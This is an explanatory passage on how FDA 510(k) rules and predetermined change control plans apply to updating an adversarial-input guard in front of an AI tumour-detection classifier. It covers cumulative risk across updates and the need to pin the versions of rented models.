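In the United States, the manufacturer of such a device often has to file a 510(k), a notification arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer has to file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance after a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives non-binding advice on applying this rule.

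Under the advice, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device, probably needs no new 510(k). A guard that only refuses malformed files might qualify for this exemption. A denoiser probably doesn't, because it alters every scan that the classifier reads and might erase a small tumour. The manufacturer then has to assess whether the guard creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or could significantly affect clinical performance. If either is true, a new 510(k) is probably necessary.

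A significant effect counts whether it is good or bad, so the requirement applies even if the guard makes the device much safer. It also applies despite good test results if the risk assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect. The manufacturer has to compare each version with the device as last cleared. If ten guard updates each cause the device to miss another 0.2% of tumours, no single update looks important, but together they cause it to miss another 2%.

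The FDA notes that a planned, modular design makes unintended effects on other parts of the code less likely. This is true of ordinary code, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it is less reassuring for a learned guard and classifier, because one model can depend on the other's outputs even when their code is cleanly separated.

A new guard that transforms inputs changes the approved product in practice, even if every weight in the classifier stays the same. The clearance covers the device, and the device's output is f(g(x)), where g is the guard and f is the classifier.

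Manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance. A law of December 2022 lets them make a change without a new submission if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for devices that use AI, and a plan for the tumour detector's guard might fill them in as follows:

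1. A description of the planned changes. The manufacturer may retrain the denoiser on new attacks but keeps its architecture and output format.
2. A method for developing, testing and releasing them. Each new guard has to pass clean and adaptive tests with the cleared classifier, with a strict limit on newly missed tumours.
3. An assessment of their effects. The main risk is that the guard erases small tumours, and the manufacturer explains how the tests would reveal this.

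The plan has to be part of a marketing submission, so a manufacturer without a plan can't use this route for an urgent patch. The plan also has to describe changes before anyone knows what the next attack will look like. Retraining the same denoiser would fit the plan above, but replacing it with a diffusion guard would not. The guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

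According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects full cybersecurity documentation for changes that may affect security, such as a new encryption algorithm or a new way of connecting to the device. The FDA looks at known security concerns more than at the type of change, and patching a guard against a published attack plainly involves such a concern. This is true even though retraining a guard might seem to be just a changed algorithm within the same software structure, which the FDA lists among the changes unlikely to affect security.

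The FDA expects medical device manufacturers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, and to assess and document every change. An unannounced change by an outside provider would make it very hard to meet these expectations, so a manufacturer that rents its classifier would need a contract that fixes the version.
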